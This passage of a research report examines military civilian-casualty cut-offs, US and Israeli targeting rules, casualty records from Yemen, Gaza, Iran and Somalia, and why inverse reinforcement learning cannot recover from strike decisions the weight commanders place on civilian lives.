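The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Its spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that "we did not find them to be either effective or useful." Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, who had advised the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs on human rights, thought the removal was a practical loss because having to set a number forced officials to discuss, before entering a conflict, what level of civilian harm was acceptable.

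No new public number is known to have replaced the cut-off. Garlasco said that civilian harm mitigation had taken its place, a cycle of training, planning, tracking casualties, investigating them, compensating victims and applying the lessons. The Pentagon formalized such a program in 2022. These steps could prevent more deaths than a cut-off would, especially deaths from mistaken identity, but outsiders cannot learn from them how many expected deaths a commander may approve.

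Planners still estimate casualties. The Joint Targeting School's 2026 course still teaches all five levels, and its longest lecture, at three hours, is on casualty analysis. The US Air Force's *AFI14-417* (2026), an instruction on targeting, also keeps the estimate as part of target development. The military may still set numerical thresholds in its rules for particular operations, which is where the 2015 instruction placed the cut-off. Those rules are usually classified, so the end of the published cut-off is better evidence of a change in what the public can see than of a change in American tolerance.

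### American rules and staffing in 2025 and 2026

The civilian-protection program that the Pentagon set up in 2022 lost most of its staff after Pete Hegseth became Defense Secretary in 2025. According to ProPublica's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), Hegseth asked top commanders to choose between cutting 65% of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and closing the program. Nine chose the 65% cut, which preserved the most of the program. Two others rejected all three options and asked to keep the full program.

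Hegseth cut the program much further, and by the time the United States began attacking Iran in 2026, it had fallen from just under 200 people to about two dozen, some of them part-time. CENTCOM had told Hegseth's office that it needed at least nine of its 16 specialists, but it had one. On the first day of the war, an American strike hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab and killed more than 100 children. According to early accounts of the Pentagon's investigation, outdated intelligence was to blame. Senators have asked whether the staff cuts contributed, but ProPublica's reporting does not establish that they did.

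Hegseth also told generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement." The remark indicates the direction of policy but includes no figure for acceptable civilian deaths. In April 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, proposed restarting the program with 70 full-time staff, about 35% of its former size. In August, ProPublica described this as a possible partial restoration.

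The generals may have valued civilian lives more than Hegseth did, but the poll isn't clear evidence of that, because CENTCOM made a military argument in its memo to him. CENTCOM warned that losing the specialists would raise the risk of misidentifying targets and make American attacks less efficient. In a separate memo, the program was described as making US forces "more lethal". Officers who wanted to protect civilians might have chosen these arguments as the most likely to persuade Hegseth, but officers who cared only about hitting the right targets could have written the same memos.

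### Israel's orders of October 2023

On 7 October 2023, gunmen led by Hamas killed 1,200 people in Israel and took more than 250 hostages into Gaza, according to Israeli tallies. In December 2024, The New York Times published an investigation into the orders the Israeli military issued in response. The newspaper had interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who helped choose and vet targets.

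Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war* (2024) summarizes an investigation which found that, immediately after Hamas's attack, the military gave mid-ranking officers authority to strike a wide range of targets where up to 20 civilians risked being killed. This meant they could attack an ordinary fighter at home among relatives and neighbours, rather than only when he was alone outside, as before. On a few occasions, the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. Common Dreams, an American news site, reports from the same investigation that authorized strikes on some senior Hamas leaders could endanger more than 100.

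The military also changed its daily limit on the number of civilians that all strikes together could endanger. Common Dreams quotes an order of 8 October that allowed up to 500 a day, and describes this as removing a previous limit. Reuters reports only that the military removed its daily limit. Commanders may have first raised the limit and later dropped it, but neither summary gives that sequence.

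These limits, too, applied to estimates. The military often made them with what the Times called "a crude statistical model", based mainly on mobile phone use across an area rather than lengthy surveillance of each building. An officer who approved a strike with an estimate of 20 might therefore have had only a rough idea of how many people were inside. From November 2023 the military tightened its rules, including by halving the number of civilians officers could endanger in strikes on low-level targets. The Times found that the rules were still far more permissive than before the war.

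The Israeli military, in a reply to the Times that Reuters also summarizes, acknowledged changing its rules of engagement after 7 October but maintained that it had fought lawfully throughout. According to The Forward, an American Jewish newspaper, it also noted that Hamas embeds itself among civilians and makes no effort to follow the laws of war. That could explain why striking Hamas would endanger more civilians than striking an army in the open, but not why the limit rose so suddenly, since Hamas already operated among civilians before October 2023.

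The main public figures, including the one-off ceiling for the Mosul bank, are:

| Period | Target | Reported limit per strike | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | US invasion of Iraq | 30 | Defense Daily |
| After 2001 | Osama bin Laden | 30 | Gersten, in Defense Daily |
| Much of the Obama presidency | Most US targets | 0 | Defense Daily |
| January 2016 | Mosul bank, one strike only | 50 | CNN |
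| Later in the campaign against ISIS | Critical ISIS targets | 10 | WCCB Charlotte |
| October 2023 | Wide range of targets in Gaza | 20 | Reuters |
| Early in the Gaza war | Some senior Hamas leaders | Over 100 | Common Dreams |

The table mixes casualties, deaths and people at risk because the sources use different measures. Since casualties include the injured, a limit of 30 casualties would normally permit fewer than 30 expected deaths.

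### The orders and the officer survey

The 2023 orders seem to contradict the survey experiment, published in 2020, in which Israeli officers accepted fewer civilian deaths than American officers did. Israel's limit for ordinary fighters was 20 civilian deaths, whereas the typical American limit Gersten gave was zero, even for a low-level commander.

Both sets of evidence could be accurate. The officers answered hypothetical questions in a study published more than three years before the war, while the high command wrote its orders within hours of a massacre. The officers surveyed may also have held different views from the generals who issued the orders. Or the generals may have valued Palestinian civilians as much as before but believed that killing each Hamas fighter had become far more important, in which case the anticipated military advantage had changed but k had not. The limit of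 20 is consistent with all three explanations.

The two armies also fought under different conditions. The United States was fighting ISIS thousands of miles from home, mostly in support of local ground forces, and could often wait for a better opportunity. Israel was responding to an attack on its own territory. The published figures don't allow a fair comparison, which would need Israeli and American decisions about similar targets under a similar threat.

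### What a cut-off means

The Joint Chiefs define the cut-off as a threshold above which a target goes to the Secretary of Defense or the president for review, unless they have delegated the decision. Under a cut-off of 20, a local commander must therefore seek approval for a strike estimated to kill 21 civilians, and may receive it. The main mistake a system could make with these numbers is to treat them as the most civilian deaths a state will accept.

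A commander whose cut-off is 20 expected civilian casualties is not instructed to reach that number, and must still take precautions to keep casualties down. Israel's daily total comes closer to a budget, because each strike used up part of it. But a daily total has little to do with the proportionality rule, which applies to each attack separately. A plainly excessive attack could fall within the limit on a day with few strikes, and a lawful one could exceed it on a busy day.

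A cut-off is not a legal limit either. With a cut-off of 20, a strike expected to kill five civilians to destroy an empty truck may well be illegal, and one expected to kill 25 may be legal if the target is important enough. The Joint Chiefs warn against treating their method as state practice for the purposes of customary law, and add that it can reflect policy limits stricter than the law. Graham (2018), a legal scholar, argues that targeting staff must not apply the cut-off "presumptively" or "conclusively", so an estimate below it should not create even a presumption that the strike is proportionate. He also rejects the claim by some journalists and human rights groups that having a cut-off is itself a war crime.

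Commanders may treat the number as a legal limit anyway. Jason Wright, a US Army lawyer who advised a division headquarters in Iraq in 2007 and 2008, found that American forces judged proportionality almost entirely by the rules of engagement. Lawyers' training rarely encouraged them to consult the treaties first. Wright (2012) points out in *'Excessive' ambiguity* that the five-level estimate does not define what is excessive. When he once asked three experts at a training course what is excessive, their answers ranged from harm that would "shock the conscience" to harm that was merely "unreasonable". An officer faced with such disagreement may well rely on a clear number in the rules of engagement.

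A cut-off still shows how much expected harm senior leaders are willing to leave to a subordinate's judgement. When Israel raised the figure for mid-ranking officers to 20, its high command decided that it did not need to examine each strike that might kill a family. That was a choice about civilians' lives, even if the officers then rejected many strikes. Differences between cut-offs are also evidence of how leaders ranked targets. The American limits for bin Laden and for a low-level commander imply that leaders thought killing bin Laden could justify more civilian casualties.

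Requests to exceed a cut-off are better evidence of the upper limit, though weaker than one might conclude from Gersten's account. If Austin approved every request for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians, he was willing to accept at least 15 deaths in those cases. But Gersten presumably called only when he thought the target justified it, and officers may never have proposed the strikes that Austin would have refused. A system would need some examples of refusals to find Austin's upper limit.

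The cut-off can also change the estimates. Under the 2015 instruction, analysts can bring an estimate below the limit by restricting an attack to the day or night, and planners can choose a smaller weapon. Both changes may protect civilians. But a commander who wants to avoid calling headquarters has a reason to prefer optimistic assumptions about how many people are at home. If a system found many approved strikes with estimates of nine or 10 under a cut-off of 10, it could not infer that commanders thought 10 deaths acceptable and 11 wrong, because they may only have wanted to avoid the call.

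### The weight given to children

All these limits count people equally. The treaty text largely does too, since it refers to "civilian life" without mentioning age. But the legal scholars René Provost and Vishakha Wijenayake report evidence that militaries weigh harm to children more heavily than the text requires.

If commanders give extra weight to children's lives, the published numbers miss part of what they care about. The American casualty formula counts an infant and a 40-year-old as one person each. According to the instruction, planners have no precise way to predict the make-up of the civilian population. It defines the edge of the danger area by the risk to someone standing in a summer-weight uniform, a standard that fits children poorly. A commander could still give children extra weight by waiting for a school to empty, or by rejecting a strike that was well below the cut-off.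 A system that learned only from cut-offs would miss this and might infer that the commander was indifferent to age.

The evidence about children also suggests that conduct can be stricter than stated principles. An AI system built only on the wording of the proportionality rule would have no reason to treat a strike expected to kill five children differently from one expected to kill five adults. An officer who hesitated longer over the first strike would be following a stricter standard than the treaty sets.

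## What do casualty records show about tolerance of civilian deaths?

Cut-offs and orders apply to the deaths that planners expect, while casualty records count the people who died. A high toll may mean that commanders knowingly accepted many deaths, or that they estimated badly or bombed the wrong building. A single record rarely shows which explanation is right, but a series of records can show whether an army changed its methods after its strikes killed more civilians than planners predicted.

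### How governments, monitors and health authorities count

The Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026) describes how the Pentagon assesses allegations that its operations harmed civilians. Allegations can come from aircrews, journalists, aid groups or private individuals. Staff first look for an American operation near the reported time and place. If they find none, they may recommend ending the review. Otherwise they decide whether the operation "more likely than not" killed or injured civilians. The unit doing this must not have taken part in the operation, and it can use surveillance video and planning data that outsiders don't have.

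That standard of proof is far lower than a criminal court's, but an allegation that staff cannot match to an operation does not meet it. The American count also leaves out civilians who lost their legal protection by taking part in the fighting, so a dispute about what a victim was doing can determine whether the death is counted.

Casualty monitors work from local news reports and other public sources. Airwars grades an allegation of civilian harm "weak" if it has a single source, "fair" if two or more credible sources report it and an armed force probably acted nearby, and "confirmed" if a specific force has accepted responsibility. Sources often disagree about how many people died, so Airwars records a minimum and a maximum.

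It can also be hard to tell who carried out a strike. An analysis in Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, criticised Airwars for listing some strikes as possibly American when the sources mentioned only "international partners". Airwars added a category for unknown international forces in Somalia in August 2024, according to its *US Forces in Somalia*.

Monitors and governments both miss deaths. In December 2017 the American-led coalition against ISIS killed three civilians in a strike on a weapons store in eastern Syria. The monitor Airwars had no record of the strike until the coalition confirmed it in 2019. But official counts are usually lower. The coalition accepted responsibility for 1,417 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria, while Airwars estimated at least 8,300. A system that used the coalition's figure would estimate about one-sixth as many civilian deaths from the strikes as one that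 used Airwars's minimum.

Official counts can also change long after a strike. In 2019 US Africa Command (AFRICOM) claimed that more than 100 strikes in Somalia since 2017 had not killed any civilians, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*. On the same day Amnesty International alleged that five of the strikes had killed 14 civilians. AFRICOM had counted an April 2018 strike near the town of El Burr as killing no civilians. Airwars records that after a year of denials, AFRICOM admitted in April 2019 that the strike had killed a woman and a child, both civilians. In 2025, after civil society groups sent new information, AFRICOM added a teenage boy to the count.

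Health authorities mostly count bodies that reach hospitals, so they can record victims whom no journalist wrote about but miss people still under the rubble. Doctors often cannot tell who fired the weapon or whether the victim was a fighter.

Any of these counts can include the same person twice. Israel bombed the Jabalia refugee camp in Gaza on 31 October 2023 and hit the same spot the next day, so someone whose body rescuers found on 2 November could appear in the toll for both strikes.

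### The Pentagon's report on 2025

The Pentagon concluded that American forces killed 153 civilians and injured 243 in 2025, compared with two killed and two injured in 2024 (Al-Monitor, 2026). All the 2025 casualties came from three air strikes in Yemen in April, during a campaign against the Houthis, an armed group that was attacking ships in the Red Sea. A strike in the capital, Sanaa, killed five people, and one on the oil port of Ras Isa killed 80. The Pentagon's table lists 68 killed and 47 injured in the third strike, near the city of Saada, but its text reverses the two numbers. The table is probably right, because only its figures add up to the published totals.

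These totals may rise because, when the Pentagon compiled them, CENTCOM was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen and AFRICOM three in Somalia. For the three completed Yemen cases, staff relied on intelligence, imagery and public reporting. They did not visit the sites or interview witnesses because the area was contested. *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026) reports that the Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counts at least 238 killed and 467 injured in the same campaign. The open cases could account for some of the 85-death difference between the two counts, but the Pentagon gave no provisional figures for those cases.

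The 153 deaths also exclude everyone killed on the boats that the United States began bombing in the Caribbean and the Pacific in September 2025. Turse puts the number killed by the end of that year at more than 120. The regional headquarters, Southern Command, assessed that it had probably caused no civilian casualties. The Pentagon did not explain its reasoning for these strikes and referred readers to the chapter of its Law of War Manual on who counts as a civilian. The Trump administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists", while experts cited by Turse call the attacks extrajudicial killings. A senior officer said in a classified briefing that some of those killed in the first attack may have been victims of human trafficking. If the critics are right that the people on board were civilians, the total for 2025 exceeds 270, even though the number of known deaths is unchanged.

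In the same document, the Pentagon claimed a "strong record of compliance with the law of war" and said its forces routinely follow policies stricter than the law. Human Rights Watch's *US Military Claims Legal Compliance Amid Unlawful Killings* (2026) disputes this and calls for investigations of the Ras Isa and Saada strikes as possible war crimes. The casualty figures cannot settle the argument because proportionality depends on the harm commanders expected and the advantage they anticipated, and the Pentagon published neither for any of the three strikes.

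Ras Isa is probably the better evidence of tolerance. CENTCOM said at the time that it had attacked the port to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue and had not intended to harm Yemenis, according to the Associated Press's *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026). Planners who bomb a working fuel port should expect workers to be there, though they may have expected far fewer than 80 deaths. The Saada strike hit a detention centre for migrants, and according to Turse it killed and injured dozens of Ethiopian civilians and no combatants. If the attackers knew who was inside, they may not have had a lawful target at all. If they did not know, the 68 deaths came from a mistake and are weak evidence of what they would have accepted.

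The Pentagon also decided, without giving a reason, that condolence payments were "not appropriate" for any of the three strikes. The law does not require such payments, but the Pentagon had promised them after a mistaken drone strike killed 10 people in Afghanistan in 2021. The refusal is much better evidence of how officials treated the victims' families after the strikes than of how commanders weighed the victims' lives beforehand.

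### Gaza

The New York Times investigation into Israel's orders of October 2023, *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*, also used casualty data from Airwars. The investigation reports that Airwars documented 136 strikes that month that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had recorded in any comparable period anywhere since its founding. The count of 15 can include fighters as well as civilians.

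Israel's later strikes in October are better evidence of tolerance than its first ones. After dozens of strikes with many deaths, commanders could see what their methods were doing, and the military did not tighten its rules until November. But even for a later strike, a toll of 15 deaths does not show how many deaths the officer who approved the strike expected, or how much the target was worth.

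Estimates of the share of civilians among the dead vary widely. Airwars counts 126 to 143 civilians and 12 to 24 fighters killed in the Jabalia strike of 31 October, a civilian share of 84% to 92%. For an attack in al-Mawasi in July 2024, it counts 55 to 150 civilians and 2 to 12 fighters. Both attacks were exceptionally deadly, so neither represents the war as a whole.

Gaza's health ministry publishes a death toll for the whole war that does not separate civilians from fighters. To estimate civilian deaths, analysts usually subtract an estimate of the fighters killed, which comes mainly from the Israeli military. In August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported on a classified Israeli intelligence database that listed about 8,900 fighters as dead or probably dead as of May 2025. The ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then, so about 83%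 of the dead would be civilians. The Israeli military said the figures were incorrect. Israeli officials had publicly claimed to have killed about 20,000 fighters, which would put the civilian share at about 62%.

Both calculations have weaknesses. The database could omit fighters whom Israeli intelligence never identified, which would make the calculated civilian share too high. The ministry's total omits many bodies under the rubble, and nobody knows how many of those were fighters. Even Israel's public claim implies that most of the dead were civilians, so the dispute is mainly about how large that majority is. A system could not infer a tolerance for civilian deaths from either percentage, because the civilian share also depends on where Hamas fought, how many residents had fled and how often Israeli intelligence was wrong.

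### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American attack on Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary military investigation found that American forces had meant to strike an adjacent Iranian base that had once included the school building. CENTCOM officers had set the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Investigators did not yet know why nobody had double-checked the data.

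Reported death tolls range from 108 to 182. Doctors at the local hospital estimated on the first day that they had at least 108 bodies and warned that this was probably an undercount. Iranian state media reported about 150 deaths the next day and 168 soon afterwards, according to an Associated Press (2026) reconstruction. The New York Times reported a toll of at least 175, citing Iranian officials. The highest figure comes from a CNN report, KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, which attributes a toll of 168 children and 14 teachers to state media.

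The number 168 thus appears both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed. The most detailed count fits better with 168 as the total. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* reports that Airwars spent months checking identities and named 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 34 adults. It puts the full toll between 157 and 168. If 168 children had died, Airwars would have missed 45 of them while finding more than twice as many adults as the 14 teachers in the CNN report. The tolls of 175 and 182 may therefore partly result from counting adults twice, though no source has confirmed this.

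The Pentagon has released very little. As of June, the United States had not officially admitted harming civilians and had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, according to Airwars (2026). The August casualty report covers 2025, so it does not include Minab, and Senator Jack Reed complained in his *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report* that Congress had received no separate account. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek. The explanation about outdated data therefore relies on what officials told reporters.

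If that explanation is right, the planners thought they were attacking a military building, and the deaths of more than 150 people are almost no evidence of how many civilians they would knowingly have killed to destroy it. However a system formally handles false beliefs, it should not record Minab as a case in which American commanders accepted 157 deaths.

Minab does provide some evidence about care. In an invented example, an army plans to strike 500 buildings. One in 100 has become a school or a home since anyone last checked, and a strike on such a building kills 40 people. The army may estimate zero civilian deaths for every strike, but the campaign will kill about 200 civilians by mistake. If a fresh check would reduce the errors to one in 1,000, it would save about 180 of them. Commanders who know this and skip the check are accepting those deaths in return for speed, even though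 the record of each strike doesn't show that choice.

Much therefore depends on what the commanders knew. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the strike is stronger evidence of carelessness than an unforeseeable error would be. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated data in itself shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. That seems likely for a building whose use had changed so visibly, but a firm judgement needs the investigators' account of who received the warnings and how much time they had.

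An army's efforts to find its mistakes are also evidence of care for civilians. When a senator asked CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Bradley Cooper, about public allegations that nearly 40 strikes had hit Iranian schools and hospitals, Cooper said his staff had not examined them. According to Just Security's *Congress Can Act Now on U.S. DoD Inspector's Report*, he told a House committee five days later that he and his team had spent the weekend assessing the allegations, and that only the one about Minab matched an American strike. A weekend's review of that many allegations, by a command with one civilian harm specialist left, is weak evidence that the others were wrong.

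### AI-assisted targeting in Somalia

Records can also be used to ask whether a new technology changed how much harm an army causes. In November 2026 Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, published an Airwars investigation of American strikes in Somalia before and after the arrival of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find people and vehicles in drone footage. Maven reached an airbase in Somalia in December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the results, which cover the two years on either side of that date:

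| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. Minimum deaths per strike rose by about a third, from 0.39 to 0.52. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but one in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine, so a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

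The rules changed at about the same time. Earlier in 2017 President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a requirement of near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each, with or without AI. AFRICOM counted 35 airstrikes in 2017 and 47 in 2018, according to its *U.S. Africa Command commander-directed review reveals civilian casualties*. Most of the 2017 strikes came before Maven arrived, so the faster pace had probably begun before then.

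The data are uneven. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and Airwars later refined it. When Airwars launched its Somalia database in 2020, it listed 61 events since 2007 in which American forces had allegedly harmed civilians. AFRICOM had confirmed, or Airwars had graded "fair", only 31 of them, according to The Intercept (2020).

Ideally, researchers would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which were which. In March 2026, a military spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that the military had "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI (Airwars, 2026). Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed to the rise, and concludes only that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that conclusion,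 but not the stronger claim that AI caused the additional deaths. Palantir, which supplies the Maven software, told the investigators that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but the Somali data don't support that claim either.

In Manson's book, Colin Carroll, who led the integration of Maven, says Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and Manson writes that the operational risks of a mistake were lower there. If officials chose to try out an unproven system in Somalia because mistakes there carried less risk for them, they were taking less care with Somali lives than with others. But Carroll's remark is one official's recollection, and the programme may also have used Somalia because it had trained its first models on thousands of hours of Somali drone footage.

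### Whose strikes leave a record?

The incident counts in Airwars' *Civilian Casualty Archive* reflect where Airwars has worked and where local people could publish what they saw. The archive lists 8,114 incidents in Syria, 1,791 in the Palestinian territories, 1,029 in Iraq, 621 in Somalia and 205 in Ukraine. Sudan is not among its countries. These differences don't mean that Ukrainian civilians are 40 times safer than Syrians were, or that the armies fighting in Sudan have harmed no civilians.

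Records of decisions are even scarcer. Monitors have documented harm from Russian strikes in Syria in some detail, but no Russian casualty cut-off or pre-strike estimate is publicly known, nor is one known for either main force in Sudan. Almost everything in the public record about how many deaths commanders expected comes from the United States and Israel. A system that used this evidence to infer what states tolerate would mostly learn about two countries with a free press, officials willing to talk and very accurate weapons.

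This could mislead the system in either direction. Armies that document their strikes may also try harder to avoid killing civilians, in which case the system would underestimate the tolerance of armies that don't document theirs. If it compared admitted deaths instead, it would judge an army that acknowledged 153 to be more tolerant of civilian deaths than one that acknowledged none. Even close allies differ in how thoroughly they examine their own strikes. Airwars' *New analysis reveals extent of US erosion of civilian protection commitments* reports major improvements in the Netherlands in 2025, but rates Britain "Uncommitted" to reducing the civilian harm its forces cause.

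Casualty records also omit the strikes that commanders refused. If an officer sees children near a target and calls off the attack, nobody dies and monitors have nothing to record. Outsiders learn of such refusals only if someone involved discloses them.

The American record is also becoming less complete. AFRICOM announced at least 104 airstrikes in Somalia in the first 11 months of 2026, but in 2025 it stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian harm assessments with its announcements, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). A system that treated missing assessments as zero deaths would infer that the strikes had become harmless, even if only the reporting had changed.

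## Can the value placed on a civilian life be worked out from strike decisions?

A value learner could study which strikes commanders approve and refuse, and try to calculate how much weight they give to a civilian's life. It could learn little from the public record alone, because the same strike is consistent with very different weights. Secret military records could narrow the range, but only if the learner's designers also made assumptions about commanders that no record of decisions can confirm.

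### A simple model of approval

Suppose a commander compares what a strike would gain with the civilian deaths it would cause. Let M be the military gain the commander expects, in points on some scale. Let C be the number of civilian deaths the commander expects, and let λ (the Greek letter lambda) be the weight on each death, also in points of military gain. Compared with not striking, the strike is then worth

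M − λC

The weight λ is the advantage a commander requires to accept one death. It is roughly the inverse of the missing legal coefficient k, which is the harm that one unit of advantage can justify. However, λ describes how someone actually chooses rather than what the law allows.

Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) use a model of this form in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They treat a person's values as a weighted sum of several goals and infer the weights from behaviour. They have tested the method only in two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's.

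No commander follows such a formula exactly, so researchers usually assume noisy rationality, which means that people choose better options more often than worse ones and make more mistakes when the options are close. In the strike model, this gives

probability of approval = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(M − λC)/σ))

where e is about 2.718 and σ (sigma) is the amount of noise. Take an invented commander with λ = 2 and σ = 2, and a target worth 10 points. The commander approves the strike 95% of the time if it would kill two civilians, 73% of the time if it would kill four, 50% if five and 5% if eight. With less noise the drop would be steeper, and with a great deal of noise every decision would be close to a coin toss.

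Rawat and Rust show that economists and AI researchers reached the same formula from different starting points. In the economists' version, people always choose the best option, and the noise comes from information they have and the observer lacks, not from mistakes. This is often realistic for strikes, since a commander may have watched an hour of drone video that never entered the record.

A system can recover λ only relative to the scale of M. Multiplying M, λ and σ by ten leaves every probability unchanged, so an army that scores targets out of 10 with a λ of 2 behaves exactly like one that scores them out of 100 with a λ of 20. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this kind of ambiguity as harmless because rescaling doesn't change which options a person prefers. That is true for one commander, but the ambiguity makes armies difficult to compare. If one army gives 10 points to any command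 post and another gives 10 only to a national headquarters, they could have the same λ and still accept very different numbers of deaths for the same building.

The model also sets the value of not striking at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that this sort of assumption is far from harmless, since choices reveal only differences in value between options. Suppose that leaving a rocket crew alone has a value of −4 points, because the crew will fire on a town. The strike is then worth 14 points more than waiting instead of 10, and a commander who would only just accept five deaths has a λ of 2.8 instead of 2.

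### One strike, several values

A commander is indifferent when M = λC, so at that point λ = M/C. In another invented example, an analyst scores a target at 10 points and the strike kills five civilians. The value of λ depends on what the commander believed beforehand:

| What the commander believed | M | C | λ at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strike would gain 10 points and kill five people | 10 | 5 | 2 |
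| The strike would gain 10 points and kill one person | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| The strike would gain 30 points and kill five people | 30 | 5 | 6 |

The target, the bomb and the death toll are the same in every row, but λ, the weight on a civilian life, varies by a factor of five. If the commander expected no civilian deaths, as the planners at Minab apparently did, then λC is zero whatever λ is, so λ cannot be inferred from the strike.

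Even these figures assume that the commander was exactly undecided. An approval normally gives only an upper limit on λ. In the first row, a commander with a λ of 2 might barely approve the strike, but one with a λ of 0.1, or one who gave civilians no weight at all, would approve it too. Finding a lower limit requires a strike that the commander refused.

The same difficulty arises outside war. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of a shopper named Ben who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we knew that Ben hates anchovies, a mistake would be the more likely explanation, but we couldn't learn that from the choice alone.

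Many researchers avoid the problem by assuming that people's beliefs match the real odds, which Rawat and Rust call a strong identifying assumption. It would often be false for strikes. At al-Jadidah, for example, the officer who approved the strike did not know about the civilians in the building. Researchers can sometimes infer beliefs from known goals instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study in which researchers could infer what professional tennis players believed about their own serves, because servers are known to want to win the game. Outsiders usually know neither the beliefs nor the goals behind a strike.

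A system that knew both M and C would still not know what the gain was for. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that, in general, value can be moved from one stage of a chain of events to another without changing any choice. In the Mosul case, commanders may have wanted to destroy the cash for its own sake, or they may have wanted fighters to go unpaid months later. Both accounts predict the same decision about the bank. They would diverge if ISIS found another source of money, because destroying cash would then be worth less to commanders who wanted fighters to go unpaid, but just as much to commanders who wanted the cash destroyed for its own sake.

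### Why a cut-off is not a price

Under the model, the commander should accept up to M/λ civilian deaths, so the limit rises in proportion to the target's value, M. Suppose a local commander instead uses a fixed cut-off, approving every strike expected to kill up to 20 civilians and none expected to kill more. Then λ appears to be 0.5 for a target worth 10 points and 5 for a target worth 100. The apparent weight on a civilian life is ten times higher for the second target, although the commander applied the same limit to both.

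A cut-off of zero fits even worse, because no finite λ produces it for a target with any value at all. Even a tiny gain would justify a small enough expected loss. The American limit for most ISIS targets was zero, but it only determined who could decide on a strike, as General Austin's readiness to exceed it showed. It therefore doesn't imply that civilian lives were given infinite weight.

Researchers call this mistake a misspecified choice set, meaning that the system is wrong about which options the person had. Here, it wrongly assumes that the commander could have approved a strike above the cut-off. Rachel Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that such errors can sometimes be catastrophic for what a system infers. Decisions below the cut-off are more useful because the commander is free to approve or reject those strikes.

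Some rules cannot be expressed as a single weight, λ, on each civilian death. A commander might accept five incidental deaths to destroy a target worth 10 points, but refuse to kill one civilian deliberately, even for 1,000 points. The first decision implies that λ is at most 2, and the second that it is at least 1,000. No value of λ fits both, although the commander is consistent and is following the law. A designer could add a separate term for deliberate killing, but only if they already knew that the distinction mattered.

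### Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem

Besides what commanders believed and what they were allowed to do, the system has to infer how well they turn their goals into decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann call this process the planner, and it includes all of a person's skill, biases and errors. The term does not refer to the military planners who estimate casualties. The planner and the person's goals together produce behaviour, and the system observes only the behaviour.

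Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any goals, some planner turns those goals into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the goals and always produce the observed behaviour. Even a complete record of strikes therefore cannot rule out any set of goals.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation, as scientists do when many theories fit the same data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. They then construct three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be, and a fourth that reverses the sensible one. In the strike case, the sensible explanation would be that commanders want military gain, want to avoid civilian deaths, and choose fairly well but with some errors. The other four would be:

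| What commanders want | How they choose |
|---|---|
| Nothing. All outcomes are equally good | They follow a fixed script that happens to list these strikes |
| To make exactly the decisions they made | They take the best option every time |
| To avoid making exactly the decisions they made | They take the worst option every time |
| More civilian deaths and less military gain | They choose as someone with the opposite goals would |

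Any correct explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the commanders' decisions, so it can't be much shorter than a description of those decisions. The first three explanations are close to that minimum because each adds only a line or two to the description. The sensible explanation must also specify the commanders' errors, such as how far they overestimate a target's value and under what conditions. The fourth explanation reverses both the goals and the way of choosing in the sensible one, which adds almost nothing to its length. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish a commander who values civilian lives from one who wants civilians dead and is very bad at achieving it.

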